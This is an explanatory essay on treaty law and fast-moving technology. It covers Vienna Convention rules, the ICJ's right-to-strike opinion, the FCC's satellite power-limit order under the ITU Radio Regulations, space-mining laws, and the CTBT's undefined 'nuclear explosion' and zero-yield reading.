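# Treaties on New Technologies: Conflicts with National Rules, Disputed Readings, and Lessons for an Agreement on Frontier AI

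## How a treaty binds a state, and what national law can and cannot change

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. It may be called a convention, protocol, covenant or accord, but the name makes no legal difference. Treaties divide up the radio spectrum, ban chemical weapons and set the rules of air traffic. Two problems recur when the technology they cover changes quickly. A state's own law may permit or require what the treaty forbids, or governments that accept the same text may disagree about what it requires.

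An invented case contains both. Northland and Southland share a border, and each has promised by treaty not to let any station on its territory "broadcast" on a frequency that both reserve for aircraft in distress. A Northland telecommunications act, older than the treaty, lets the regulator license a low-power station on any frequency that nobody else in the country is using. A farm cooperative gets a licence and begins sending soil readings from mast to mast on the distress frequency. The licence is valid, and the cooperative has broken no Northland law. But pilots over Southland hear the interference, and Southland's foreign ministry complains to Northland's.

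### Signature, ratification, entry into force

Most of the rules for such a complaint are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Southland must first show that Northland is a party to the frequency treaty, and a signature often does not prove that. States can agree that signature alone will bind them (Article 12), but otherwise they usually provide for ratification, a later formal act by which a government confirms its consent to the other states. People often use "ratification" to mean the parliamentary vote that comes before this act. That vote has no effect abroad until the government exchanges its instrument of ratification with the other side or deposits it with the depositary, the state or organisation that keeps the original text and the record of who has joined. A state that never signed can often join later by accession, which has the same effect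 as ratification.

A state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it must only avoid defeating the treaty's object and purpose, and even this duty ends once the state makes clear that it will not join (Article 18). The full duties begin when the treaty enters into force, which happens on the terms it sets or, if it sets none, once every negotiating state has consented to be bound (Article 24). A treaty does not normally apply to acts that ended before that date. This rule does not exempt Northland's old licence, because the cooperative is still transmitting.

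The Vienna Convention itself went through these stages slowly. It opened for signature on 23 May 1969 and entered into force on 27 January 1980. The United States signed on 24 April 1970, and President Nixon asked the Senate for approval in the message that opens the U.S. Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971), but the Senate has never given it. The United Nations counts 119 parties. The Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl's *Vienna Convention on the law of treaties*) lists China, Russia and the United Kingdom as parties and Iran as having signed without ratifying. It does not list France, India or Norway.

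States outside the Convention still follow much of it because many of its rules are also customary international law, which binds states through general practice that they accept as law, whether or not they have joined any treaty. The US State Department, in a statement reproduced in ASIL's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014), considers "many of the provisions" to be custom. The US ocean and weather agency, NOAA, goes a little further and writes that the country generally recognises the Convention as an authoritative restatement of custom. Because the State Department's statement does not cover every provision, a lawyer who relies on an article against a non-party has to show that the article reflects custom. This is no longer hard for the articles on interpretation, Articles 31 to 33. The International Court of Justice (2026), the principal court of the United Nations, called it well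 established that they reflect custom and applied them to a treaty of 1948.

### National law as an excuse

Article 26 of the Vienna Convention obliges parties to perform a treaty in good faith. Under Article 27, a party may not invoke its internal law to justify a failure to perform. Northland therefore cannot use its telecommunications act to justify a breach to Southland. Otherwise, any party could cancel a promise by passing a statute. Article 27 makes no exception for constitutions. Northland also could not normally excuse the breach by showing that a province had issued the licence, since a treaty covers a party's entire territory unless the parties intended otherwise (Article 29).

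Article 27 does not invalidate the licence, however. The act remains in force inside Northland, and the cooperative can generally rely on it until the regulator or the legislature intervenes. (In some countries a court may apply a treaty directly, as discussed in the section on national legislation.) Northland can therefore be in breach of the treaty while every person and office in the country obeys national law. The government then has to revoke the licence, change the act, renegotiate the treaty, leave it if its terms allow, or accept the breach and its consequences, which may include Southland suspending its own performance.

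Article 46 contains one narrow exception, which concerns how a state gave its consent, not the content of the duty. A state may plead that it consented in violation of its own rules on who can conclude treaties, but only if the violation was manifest and the rule was of fundamental importance. "Manifest" means objectively evident to any state that acts normally and in good faith. Suppose that Northland's constitution requires a referendum before any treaty, that the whole region knows this, and that the president ratified without holding one. Northland would have an argument. It would have no argument if the president had only skipped an internal cabinet rule requiring the transport minister's initials.

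A state loses even a good claim that a treaty is invalid if it learns the facts and then behaves as though the treaty were valid (Article 45). A state that does object must notify the other parties and, except in special urgency, give them at least three months to respond (Article 65). Article 46 does not help Northland, because the telecommunications act is about frequencies, not the power to make treaties.

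### Reading the text: the word "activities"

Northland can make a better argument, that the cooperative is not "broadcasting" because it sends data to one known receiver and not to the public. Articles 31 to 33 govern that argument, and the 2026 opinion of the International Court of Justice shows how to apply them to a single word.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, adopted Convention No. 87 on freedom of association in 1948. Article 3 gives workers' and employers' organisations the right to organise their "activities", but the Convention does not mention strikes. The ILO asked the Court whether the Convention nonetheless protects the right to strike. The question concerns the countries that have ratified the Convention, which number 158 according to the Los Angeles Times' *United Nations' top court says right to strike is protected* (2026).

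**Ordinary meaning, context, object and purpose (Article 31(1) and (2)).** In ordinary use, an "activity" is more or less any action in pursuit of an aim, which includes a strike. The Court also read the word in context. Article 10 of the labour convention defines an organisation as one that furthers and defends its members' interests, and the convention's express limits, on respect for national law and on the army and police, do not exclude strikes. The preamble presents freedom of association as a means of improving working conditions, and striking is a main way to do that. The convention does not mention strikes, but an interpreter may infer an exclusion from that silence only where text, context and purpose support it. A term can also have a special meaning if someone can establish that the parties intended one (Article 31(4)), and this is often the provision that matters most for a technical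 treaty.

**Subsequent agreement and practice (Article 31(3)(a) and (b)).** What the parties agree or do after concluding a treaty is evidence of what they take it to mean. The International Law Commission's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to interpretation of treaties* (2018) came out of ten years' work on this kind of evidence by the UN body that codifies international law. The text is an annex to the UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019). It contains thirteen conclusions, and these matter most in practice:

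- Conduct of any branch of the state can count, including its legislature and its courts. Conduct of companies and other private bodies does not count as practice, though it may help in assessing what the parties do.
- The parties need a common understanding that they know of and accept. It need not be legally binding. A temporary arrangement for living with a disagreement does not qualify.
- Clear, specific and repeated practice weighs more.
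- Silence can amount to acceptance when the circumstances call for a reaction. Nobody may presume acceptance from a state's silence about the views of an expert treaty body.
- Later practice can help to show whether the parties meant a term to evolve over time.
- The presumption is that parties who apply a treaty are interpreting it, not amending it.

In the strike case, the International Court of Justice found no agreed practice, because it considers that conflicting positions rule one out. An ILO committee of experts had linked strikes to the Convention since 1959, and a large majority of the parties had come to accept the link, but a number of others had objected. Practice that falls short of agreement can serve only as a supplementary means of interpretation under Article 32.

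**Other rules between the parties (Article 31(3)(c)).** The Court then turned to the two UN human rights covenants of 1966, one of which expressly protects the right to strike. Only eight parties to the labour convention have not joined that covenant, and only four have joined neither. The Court examined the conduct of each of those four and inferred that they too understood the convention to protect strikes.

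**Drafting history (Article 32).** Interpreters may use the negotiating records to confirm a meaning, or to determine it where the other steps leave the text obscure or lead to an absurd result. Employers' groups argued that the 1948 drafters had shown no intention to include strikes. Some participants wanted the records to carry extra weight because governments, employers and workers negotiate ILO texts together. The Court refused to give the records more weight than Article 32 does.

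**Several languages (Article 33).** Each authentic version has equal authority unless the parties agree otherwise, and an interpreter presumes that all versions mean the same. If a difference survives the other steps, the meaning that best reconciles the texts, in light of the purpose, prevails. Suppose that the French version of the frequency treaty has *émettre*, "to transmit", where the English has "broadcast". A data link can drown out a distress call as well as a music programme can, so the purpose favours the wider French word and Northland's defence looks weak. (Even one language can give trouble. In the strike case the Court's registry noticed that two official printings of Article 3 differed in English, and the ILO's legal adviser had to confirm which was correct.)

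The Commission and the Court both describe these steps as a single combined operation, so an interpreter does not simply stop at the first step that gives an answer. This leaves room for judgment, and the Court split ten to four. Judge Tomka thought that the labour convention protects the formation and internal running of organisations, not particular forms of economic action. Judge Xue called the opinion "an exercise of human rights advocacy rather than treaty interpretation", according to the Orlando Advocate's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court*. Pradhan (2026), in *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?*, agrees with the majority's outcome but argues that it needed stronger reasoning, consistent with state consent. Because fourteen judges with the same rules and the same file disagreed about one common word, a drafter should not expect the Vienna Convention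 to settle the meaning of a vague one.

### Who decides

With the French text against it, Northland would probably lose before a judge, but the dispute may never reach one. An international court can decide a dispute between two states only if both have consented, whether in the treaty, in a general declaration or for that one case. Article 66 of the Vienna Convention lets a party act alone in bringing one small class of disputes to the International Court of Justice, those about peremptory norms (the few rules from which no treaty may depart). Algeria, Armenia and Belarus each joined the convention with a reservation that requires the consent of every party to the dispute even in these cases, as Overheid.nl records.

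Each party first interprets the treaty for itself, and neither party's reading binds the other. A disagreement can last a long time even where it can be referred to a court. Under the ILO's constitution, questions about the meaning of its conventions go to the International Court of Justice. Employers' representatives began to contest the reading that an ILO convention protects the right to strike in 1989, but the ILO's governing body referred the question only in 2023, over the objection of the employers' group and several member states, as Leiden Law Blog's *Right to strike protected by international law* recounts. The Court's advisory opinion came 37 years after the challenge began. It is not legally binding and leaves the scope of the right open.

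### Conflict and divergent interpretation

A treaty conflict exists when a state cannot comply with a treaty and another rule at the same time. The other rule may be national, or it may come from a second treaty, in which case separate rules decide which treaty prevails. Under this strict definition, Northland has no conflict yet. Its act permits the regulator to license the cooperative but does not require it to, so the regulator can refuse and comply with both the act and the treaty. There would be a conflict if the act required the regulator to license every applicant who meets the technical conditions. Some authors define conflict more broadly to include a rule that merely permits what the treaty forbids.

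In a case of divergent interpretation, both governments accept the text as binding but disagree about what it requires. Northland can end a conflict between the treaty and its national law alone, by changing that law, but doing so would not change what "broadcast" means in the treaty. To settle a disagreement about that word, it needs Southland's agreement or a decision by someone both governments accept.

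A government whose law conflicts with a treaty has good reason to present the conflict as a disagreement about what the treaty means. If Northland writes "our act allows this", it admits the breach and offers an excuse that Article 27 rules out. It can avoid that admission by arguing, perhaps sincerely, that its act is consistent with the treaty because a data link is not a broadcast. The licence and the interference are unchanged, but Southland now has to argue about a definition, possibly with no court to hear the argument.

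National law can also affect how the treaty is read, because licences issued under it are acts of the state and can count as practice where they apply the treaty. If Northland openly issues licences for years on its narrow reading of "broadcast", and Southland says nothing when it should have protested, the silence may count as acceptance. Northland's statute would then have helped to define what Northland had promised, even though it could never excuse a breach. But the statute itself is older than the treaty, so it is not subsequent conduct, and a licence issued without considering the treaty hardly applies it. One party's practice alone has only supplementary weight, and clear opposition from the other prevents any agreed practice from forming. Southland would therefore do well to protest in writing against the first licence, even if the signal is faint.

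## Telling a breach from a disagreement about meaning

When a national rule seems to conflict with a treaty, a government or its critics can identify the kind of problem by asking five questions in order. The first three are about the texts, because a close reading sometimes settles the matter before anyone has to argue about what a word means.

1. What exactly does the treaty require, of whom and where? A limit on what a transmitter sends out is a different duty from a limit on what arrives at a point on the ground.
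2. Does the national rule compel a breach or only permit one? If it only permits one, as Northland's act did, the breach normally begins when someone uses the permission. But where a treaty obliges states to prohibit something, a permissive law can break it at once.
3. Does the treaty text itself contain a permission, and which duties does it cover? An exception to one table of limits does not extend to the next table.
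4. Does the effect cross a border? A permission that rests on a state's consent usually stops where its territory stops.
5. Does the state deny the duty or reread it? A government that pleads its own statute has no defence, but one that accepts the duty and gives the words another meaning has opened a dispute about interpretation.

### The power limits on low-orbit satellites

On 30 April 2026 the US telecommunications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), adopted an order, FCC 26-26, that appears at first to be a plain breach of the Radio Regulations, the treaty that allocates radio frequencies and sets the conditions for using them. The order lets satellite companies operating inside the United States exceed power limits that also appear in the treaty. The World Radiocommunication Conference (WRC) of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications,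 revises the treaty about every four years.

The limits protect geostationary satellites, which orbit above the equator at the same rate as the Earth rotates, so a dish on the ground can point at one permanently. Low-orbit systems such as SpaceX's Starlink use some of the same frequencies, but their satellites move across the sky. When one passes close to the line between a dish and its geostationary satellite, the dish picks up the low-orbit satellite's signal too.

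Equivalent power flux density (EPFD) is a measure of that unwanted signal. An engineer takes the power that reaches the dish from each low-orbit satellite in view, scales it down according to how weakly the dish receives from that direction, and adds up the results. In the notation of Overheid.nl's *Radioreglement 1979, Dubai, 15-12-2023* (2023), the Dutch government's copy of the Radio Regulations:

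$$\text{epfd} = 10\log_{10}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N_a} 10^{P_i/10}\cdot\frac{G_t(\theta_i)}{4\pi d_i^2}\cdot\frac{G_r(\varphi_i)}{G_{r,max}}\right]$$

Here $N_a$ is the number of satellites in view, $P_i$ the transmitter power of satellite $i$ in decibels relative to one watt, $G_t$ its antenna gain towards the dish, and $d_i$ its distance from the dish. The last fraction is the dish's sensitivity in the satellite's direction as a share of its maximum.

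Article 22 of the Radio Regulations limits equivalent power flux-density (EPFD) for several dish sizes and shares of time. For a 60 cm dish at 10.7 to 11.7 GHz, the EPFD from one system must stay at or below −174 dB (relative to one watt per square metre, in a 40 kHz band) for 90% of the time, −170.8 dB for 99% of the time, and −160 dB at all times. Every 10 dB is a tenfold increase, so the −160 dB limit is about 25 times the −174 dB limit.

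The ITU's members adopted these limits in 2000, based on system designs from the late 1990s. Low-orbit operators comply by transmitting at lower power, keeping their beams away from the geostationary arc, and using fewer satellites to serve an area on the same frequency. At first, Starlink could use only one satellite per area on each frequency.

### What the Commission put in their place

Under the FCC's *Modernizing Spectrum Sharing for Satellite Broadband* (2026), as the order is called, low-orbit and geostationary operators must first negotiate in good faith. Where they have not reached an agreement, the low-orbit operator has to show that its system meets four criteria:

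- It reduces average throughput by no more than 3%, weighted over time, on geostationary links with adaptive coding and modulation. Such links slow down under interference instead of dropping out.
- It adds no more than 0.1 percentage points to the time a link is unavailable, which comes to just under nine hours a year.
- On links without adaptive coding, such as television distribution, the interference stays at least 10.5 dB below the receiver's noise (about 9% of the noise power) for 80% of the time.
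- Its satellites do not transmit to a place on the shared frequencies when they appear within 3 degrees of the geostationary arc from there.

The operator runs the calculations on a set of sample links, at least 328 initially. The Commission expects the change to raise low-orbit capacity in a given area by 100% to 700%, because up to eight satellites could then serve that area on the same frequency.

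SpaceX and Amazon both received waivers before the new rules took effect. On 9 January 2026 the FCC's Space Bureau waived the EPFD limits for Starlink in the United States, with eight satellites per area and a 4-degree avoidance angle. Amazon received a similar waiver in February (on the 20th according to the text of the order, the 10th according to its footnote). The waivers mattered because the FCC indefinitely delayed the paragraph that contains the alternative to EPFD when it published the rules on 13 May, although it set 13 July as the general effective date. That paragraph may impose new paperwork, which the federal budget office has to review first.

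### Where the permission begins and ends

The main duty is in No. 22.5C of the Radio Regulations, which caps the equivalent power flux-density (EPFD) at any point on the Earth's surface visible from the geostationary orbit. No. 22.2 more broadly forbids low-orbit systems from causing "unacceptable interference" to geostationary networks. Under both provisions, a state is responsible for the satellite systems its notifying administration registered with the ITU, so the United States is responsible for American systems even though private companies run them.

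FCC 26-26 allows operators to exceed the EPFD limits but does not require them to, so there is no treaty conflict under the strict definition. The FCC declined to rewrite all existing licences partly because some operators might prefer to keep to the limits. This does not settle the matter, because the FCC intends operators to use the permission, and waivers had already let two of them exceed the limits.

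No. 22.5CA decides the main point. As reproduced on Overheid.nl, it lets satellite systems exceed the EPFD limits in Tables 22-1A to 22-1E "on the territory of any country whose administration has so agreed". The Commission relies on this provision in paragraphs 42, 48 and 76 of its order, and the wording is hard to read any other way. The consent must come from the country where the dish stands, not the country that registered the geostationary satellite. SES, a Luxembourg company, may therefore lose some protection for its American customers without Luxembourg's consent.

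The permission in No. 22.5CA is narrower than the order, though. It does not mention Tables 22-4A to 22-4B, which contain separate "operational" limits that protect certain larger dishes. No. 22.5I refers to these limits, and a state whose system exceeds them violates No. 22.2 unless the "concerned administrations" have agreed otherwise. If a satellite registered by Luxembourg serves a large dish in Texas, Luxembourg could argue that it is a concerned administration and has not agreed. The text of No. 22.5K, on the combined interference from all low-orbit systems, also has no clause letting a country consent for its own territory. The Commission nonetheless considers that it is removing the combined limits within the United States too, and it leaves further work on them to international bodies.

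Under No. 22.5I, a state whose system keeps to the limits, including the operational ones, counts as having met its duty under No. 22.2. A state that exceeds the limits by consent probably also loses this protection, and would have to show that its systems do not in fact cause unacceptable interference.

Whether there is a breach across the border is an engineering question. In paragraph 76 the Commission accepts that American consent covers only American territory, and it still requires US-registered systems to meet the EPFD limits in neighbouring countries that have not agreed to more. It requires no border agreements or extra safeguards because, it says, modern satellites can aim narrow beams whose power falls off sharply at the edge. For this it cites Amazon, which benefits from the change. If Starlink served Detroit under the new criteria and the EPFD at a dish across the river in Windsor,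 Ontario, exceeded the limits, the United States would be in breach in Windsor, however well the new criteria protected viewers in Detroit. SES also noted that a geostationary satellite's receiving beam may cover several countries. The Commission replied that the order concerns only signals coming down to ground stations in the United States, so interference at the satellite's own receiver does not arise.

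On the last question, the United States does not deny that the limits bind it. Before the 2023 conference, it and nine other members of the Inter-American Telecommunication Commission proposed that the 2027 conference review the limits. The 2023 conference did not adopt the proposal and instead invited technical studies, to be reported in 2027 "without any regulatory consequences". DIRECTV, Eutelsat, SES and Viasat wanted the FCC to wait for further developments at the ITU. But the conference's phrase limits what the studies can lead to and does not suspend No. 22.5CA, so the United States had no evident duty to wait.

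Paragraphs 40 to 42 of the order explain why it did not. The Commission complains of "needless procedural roadblocks and delay tactics" in the ITU working party. At its May 2025 meeting, the working party had nine contributions on the subject and four sessions to discuss them. It spent three sessions on introductions and could not agree on a title for the compiled document. The Commission offers its own record as a reference for the ITU and hopes that other countries will adopt a similar rule. It accepts that operators may face different national rules until then, but judges that the benefit to Americans outweighs this.

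### What the other operators objected to

The objections mostly concern whether the new criteria protect geostationary services well enough, which matters legally because the duty in No. 22.2 still applies. Few of them contest the Commission's reading of No. 22.5CA.

Viasat argued that a 3% loss of throughput would expose geostationary networks to significant interference. The FCC answered that Viasat had supported 3% in 2023 for interference between low-orbit systems. It also rejected Viasat's study for relying on "reserve capacity", a 1990s concept that SES calls ill-defined, though SES otherwise sides with Viasat here. The Radio Regulations already use a 3% throughput criterion in the higher bands between 37.5 and 51.4 GHz, where ITU members chose it over EPFD limits in 2019. That counts in favour of the 3% figure, although, as Eutelsat noted, geostationary operators had not spent decades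 building networks in those bands.

Eutelsat worried mainly that an average hides short periods of poor service. A customer who loses 13.62% of throughput for 1% of the day has poor service for about 15 minutes, which may be serious for a business. The Commission called this a worst case because it assumes an unusually sensitive dish and full demand on both systems at once, and it noted that Amazon could not replicate the result. It also said that operators can raise such losses in their negotiations if they occur. This answer is weaker, because a low-orbit operator that already meets the criteria has little reason to concede more.

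SES said that nobody could determine in practice whether a constellation was exceeding the permitted loss. The Commission replied that EPFD has the same problem. SES also said that companies had designed and launched satellites expecting the limits to stay, at least in the lower bands. Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Still at Odds on Sharing Rules with SES, Viasat* (2026) describes a compromise SES had offered in March, which would have kept the EPFD framework and adjusted it periodically in response to data. SpaceX rejected the plan. In the same article, the consultant Armand Musey said that power levels could probably rise safely, but that higher levels might make it difficult to add more low-orbit constellations later. The order does not resolve his concern, because it sets no limit on the combined interference from several systems.

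Much of the Commission's confidence comes from tests that SpaceX ran with Starlink in Romania, Colombia, Nigeria, Jordan and Botswana. With eight satellites and a 4-degree angle, one campaign found an average throughput loss of less than about 0.7%. The campaign in Colombia found about 0.05 percentage points of added unavailability, half of what the new rule allows. Nobody else supplied measurements, though the Commission pointed out that SES and Eutelsat could have used their own low-orbit or medium-orbit systems to make them. But SpaceX had asked for the rule change, it tested only in the lower of the two frequency ranges, and no campaign lasted through a full year of rain. The test dishes also stood near the centre of the geostationary beam, where the wanted signal is strongest. For the higher range, the order depends on simulations. In one of Amazon's, the worst link lost 2.72% of its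 throughput, close to the 3% limit. DIRECTV asked for independent tests, but the Commission refused because they would take time and staff. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC to Vote on Relaxing LEO Satellite Power Limits* (2026) reports that DIRECTV was still complaining of "significant unresolved questions" shortly before the vote.

Outside the United States, the argument has moved to the WRC that opens in Shanghai in October 2027. No agenda item covers the limits, and Gerald Adams, a law fellow at the University of Pennsylvania, conceded that no established precedent exists for adopting such a reform without one. He expected Colombia, which had helped with the tests, to support the United States, and Brazil, which has invested heavily in its own geostationary system, to oppose it. Another lawyer thought China might side with the United States because it is also building low-orbit constellations.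 These forecasts, reported in Broadband Breakfast's *U.S. Should Prioritize Satellite Spectrum Sharing at WRC, Groups Say* (2026), are individuals' views, not government positions.

*NTIA Touts Efforts to Court Foreign Regulators for 2027 World Radiocommunications Summit* (Clark, 2026) reports that US officials were courting foreign regulators by October 2026. *U.S. Finalizes Spectrum Positions Early for WRC* (Neenan, 2026) reports that in November the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce Department agency behind that effort, said the US delegation would push to extend the FCC's sharing rules internationally. The US would have less reason to campaign for changing the limits if it thought they no longer bound it.

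### Owning what a company mines in space

The answers to the same questions are much less settled for the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article II prohibits "national appropriation" of outer space, the Moon and other celestial bodies by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. In 2015 the United States passed the Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act, which entitles US citizens to own, use and sell resources they recover from an asteroid or elsewhere in space. Luxembourg followed with a law of 20 July 2017. Its first article states that space resources can be appropriated, and the rest sets up a licence for companies that want to extract them.

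Article VI makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorise and supervise them. Neither government can therefore disclaim responsibility for a mining company by pointing out that Article II refers to "national" appropriation. The treaty does not define appropriation or mention mining.

Neither law compels anyone to mine. The US act grants its entitlement only in accordance with the country's international obligations, and Congress added that it was not asserting sovereignty over, or ownership of, any celestial body. Luxembourg likewise binds its licence holders to its international obligations. A court could therefore interpret both laws as permitting only what Article II allows, which makes a strict conflict unlikely. Critics have a good reply, that a state appropriates lunar material by promising to recognise title to it, even before any mining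 begins.

The Outer Space Treaty contains no equivalent of No. 22.5CA. Supporters of the two laws rely on Article I, which leaves all states free to explore and use outer space, and they count mining as use. But the same article requires that use to benefit all countries, and Article II lists use among the forbidden means of appropriation. The 1979 Moon Agreement is more specific. It bars property in natural resources "in place" and provides for an international regime to govern their exploitation, but it has fewer than twenty parties, which do not include the United States or Luxembourg. Supporters of the laws can still cite "in place" to argue that the bar does not cover extracted material, and opponents can cite the planned regime to argue that states should not exploit the resources before it exists.

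Territorial consent cannot justify the laws either, since no state has territory on the Moon. Ice that one company takes from a lunar crater is no longer available to anyone else.

Both governments accept Article II and read it as barring states from appropriating the ground but allowing companies to own what they remove. They compare this with fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch although no state owns the water. Opponents compare it with the deep seabed, where the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea reserves the minerals for an international regime. Japan and the United Arab Emirates have since passed laws similar to the American one. In 2020 the United States and seven partners launched the Artemis Accords, a non-binding set of principles for space exploration. The Accords affirm that extracting resources does not "inherently" constitute national appropriation, which leaves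 open the possibility that some extraction might.

More than fifty states have signed the Accords, but the Outer Space Treaty has more than 110 parties, and some of them object. Russia's space agency accused the United States in 2020 of trying to expropriate outer space. At the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, other delegations have argued that only an international regime can authorise exploitation. Under the International Court of Justice's approach in the strike case, such conflicting positions prevent an agreed practice, so the Accords and the national laws can serve at most as supplementary evidence of what Article II means. In 2021, the committee's legal subcommittee set up a working group on space resources to draft recommended principles, with a plan of work that runs to 2027. The principles would not be binding, but if all parties to the treaty accepted them as a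 statement of what Article II allows, they could count as a subsequent agreement on its meaning.

The FCC can cite a numbered provision for most of what it has done, and a critic who suspects that the signal crosses the border can check with a receiver in Windsor. Whether a company that owns a tonne of lunar ice has appropriated part of the Moon depends on what the parties to the Outer Space Treaty come to accept, not on anything an instrument can measure. A government that rejects the American reading therefore has the same reason as Southland to protest in writing.

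## Defining technical terms that will outlast the technology

The parties to the Outer Space Treaty are still arguing about lunar ice partly because its drafters did not define "appropriation". Drafters can define a technical term by listing what it covers, setting a number, or describing what the thing does, or they can leave the term to its ordinary meaning. The negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty considered all four options for one prohibition in the mid-1990s. *Unfinished Business*, a history from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), explains why they left the term undefined.

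### Four drafts of one prohibition

Russia wanted the treaty to list the environments in which nobody could test, as the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did with the atmosphere, outer space and water. An official can apply a list by checking whether an item is on it, and a government knows exactly what it has promised. But a list permits whatever it omits. The 1963 treaty did not cover underground explosions, and the United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground. Russia's proposal aroused some suspicion because a list of environments might not cover very small explosions, which a laboratory could in theory conduct inside a reinforced building.

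The Pentagon asked for a threshold equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT, as a compromise after earlier calls for 1,000. A numerical threshold works well when both sides can measure the quantity in the same way, but they could not do that with explosive yield. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that capped underground weapon tests at 150 kilotons. Seismologists had to infer the yield from vibrations in the ground, and the rock under the main Soviet site carried vibrations better than the rock in Nevada, so the same reading could mean a smaller explosion at the Soviet site. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* reports that the Senate had still not approved the treaty in the Reagan years, amid arguments over Soviet cheating. According to the Nuclear Museum, it took effect only on 11 December 1990, after the two governments had agreed on more verification.

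A numerical limit also permits everything below it. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine, physicists at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, pointed out that even a nuclear test of 100 to 200 tons would let a designer study fusion in new warheads. Any limit on training compute, the subject of the worked example later on, has the same problem.

In June 1995 India proposed a ban defined by function. Besides explosions, it covered "any release of nuclear energy" that results from assembling or compressing fissile or fusion material, by chemical explosive or other means. Such a definition can cover devices that nobody has invented yet, but it may also prohibit things its author wants to keep and leave out things its author wants to ban. UNIDIR finds both faults in India's text. It would have prohibited experiments that compress small amounts of fusion fuel,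 which interested India, and allowed nuclear explosions for civil engineering, which India opposed. It would also have obliged states to prevent tests in places outside their control.

Australia's text of March 1995 prohibited "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" without defining "nuclear explosion", and these words became Article I of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Leaving a term undefined may allow governments to agree on a ban when they cannot agree on a definition. It also prevents anyone from escaping the ban by building a device that falls just outside a definition. But when a party later does something that may or may not be an explosion, the treaty has no definition to settle the question.

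### What "zero yield" means

In 1995 the nuclear powers were divided over hydronuclear experiments, in which chemical explosives squeeze a warhead's nuclear material just enough to start a small chain reaction. American officials at first read the Australian text as allowing them. Then France announced on 13 June 1995 that it would resume testing in the South Pacific that September. Protests, consumer boycotts and a lobbying campaign in Washington led both France and the United States to change their positions within two months, before the first French test. On 9 August a French spokesman said that France accepted the Australian text and, when an interviewer asked whether this ruled out hydronuclear tests, answered "zero". On 11 August President Clinton promised "a true zero yield ban", quoting the Australian wording. Britain followed in September. In March 1996 China welcomed the absence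 of a threshold but still wanted the treaty to allow peaceful nuclear explosions, which the Australian text prohibited. Russia accepted the text on 14 May.

This record is the main basis for the "zero-yield" reading. The US State Department, in wording that the Arms Control Association quotes, holds that the negotiating governments agreed to prohibit any explosion that produces a "self-sustaining, supercritical fission chain reaction". Let $k$ be the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. After $n$ generations, one fission has led to

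$$N_n = k^n$$

fissions in that generation. If $k$ is 0.9, the chain has practically died out after 100 generations. If $k$ is 1.1, there are about 14,000 fissions in the hundredth generation and the number is still growing. Physicists call the first case subcritical and the second supercritical. The zero-yield reading therefore draws its line at $k = 1$, and the name is slightly misleading, because even a subcritical experiment on plutonium releases a trace of nuclear energy. The United States runs such experiments underground and considers them lawful.

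The five nuclear powers did not all accept the reading in the same words. Britain told the conference that the treaty should permit no test explosion involving "any release of nuclear energy, no matter how small". Russia accepted a ban "without any 'thresholds'", and China said it had always opposed a threshold. As UNIDIR reports them, neither the Russian nor the Chinese statement specifies how small an event can be and still count as an explosion. The joint statement that the five issued in 2016 does not specify this either, since it repeats the words of Article I.

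NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026) quotes Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert at Middlebury College, who thinks that China and Russia may consider small chain reactions permissible. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), says that all five powers understand the ban to cover any self-sustaining chain reaction. An earlier Arms Control Association paper called the suggestion of differing national readings false. The record favours Kimball. The governments had been arguing about hydronuclear experiments, and Russia and China agreed to a ban without a threshold many months after the United States and France had publicly explained how they read the text. Russia and China should have stated any narrower reading of the ban then.

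### The accusations against Russia and China

The State Department concluded in 2020 that Russia had conducted experiments that "created nuclear yield". It also admitted that it did not know how many supercritical experiments, if any, Russia had conducted in 2019. NIPP (2025), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, reproduces the passage containing this admission. In October 2025 President Trump ordered a resumption of US testing "on an equal basis" with other countries.

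On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared others with yields in the hundreds of tons. He said China had used "decoupling", which means setting off the device in a large cavern to weaken the seismic signal. Christopher Yeaw, another State Department official, later said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. According to SpaceWar, he estimated its nuclear yield at about 10 tonnes. That estimate assumes an explosion in hard rock with no cavern around it, so the yield of a decoupled explosion would have been larger.

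Nobody outside the US government has confirmed the charge. Rob Floyd, who heads the treaty's monitoring organisation, said its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test that day, but that it can reliably detect only explosions of about 500 tonnes or more (Hansler and Atwood, 2026, *US accuses China of secret nuclear test*). Lewis found no sign of an explosion in public seismic data. China called the claims "outright lies". Russia's mission in Vienna dismissed the evidence as assumptions and strained interpretations (Gazeta.ru, 2026, *В постпредстве ответили на обвинения России и Китая в ядерных испытаниях*). Yeaw himself told a Washington audience that nobody can detect tests of very low yield, which in his view makes the treaty "basically a fig leaf" (TASS, *US Department of State claims that Russia, China conducted nuclear tests*).

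Both accused governments deny the allegations rather than argue that a small chain reaction is not an "explosion". DiNanno said that China hid its tests because it knew that they violated its commitments. The public dispute is therefore about what happened at Lop Nur, China's test site. The lack of a definition still matters, because a government that runs very small experiments can call its conduct compliant without revealing what it counts as an explosion. Under the zero-yield reading, the ban also covers explosions far smaller than the 500 tonnes that the network can detect.

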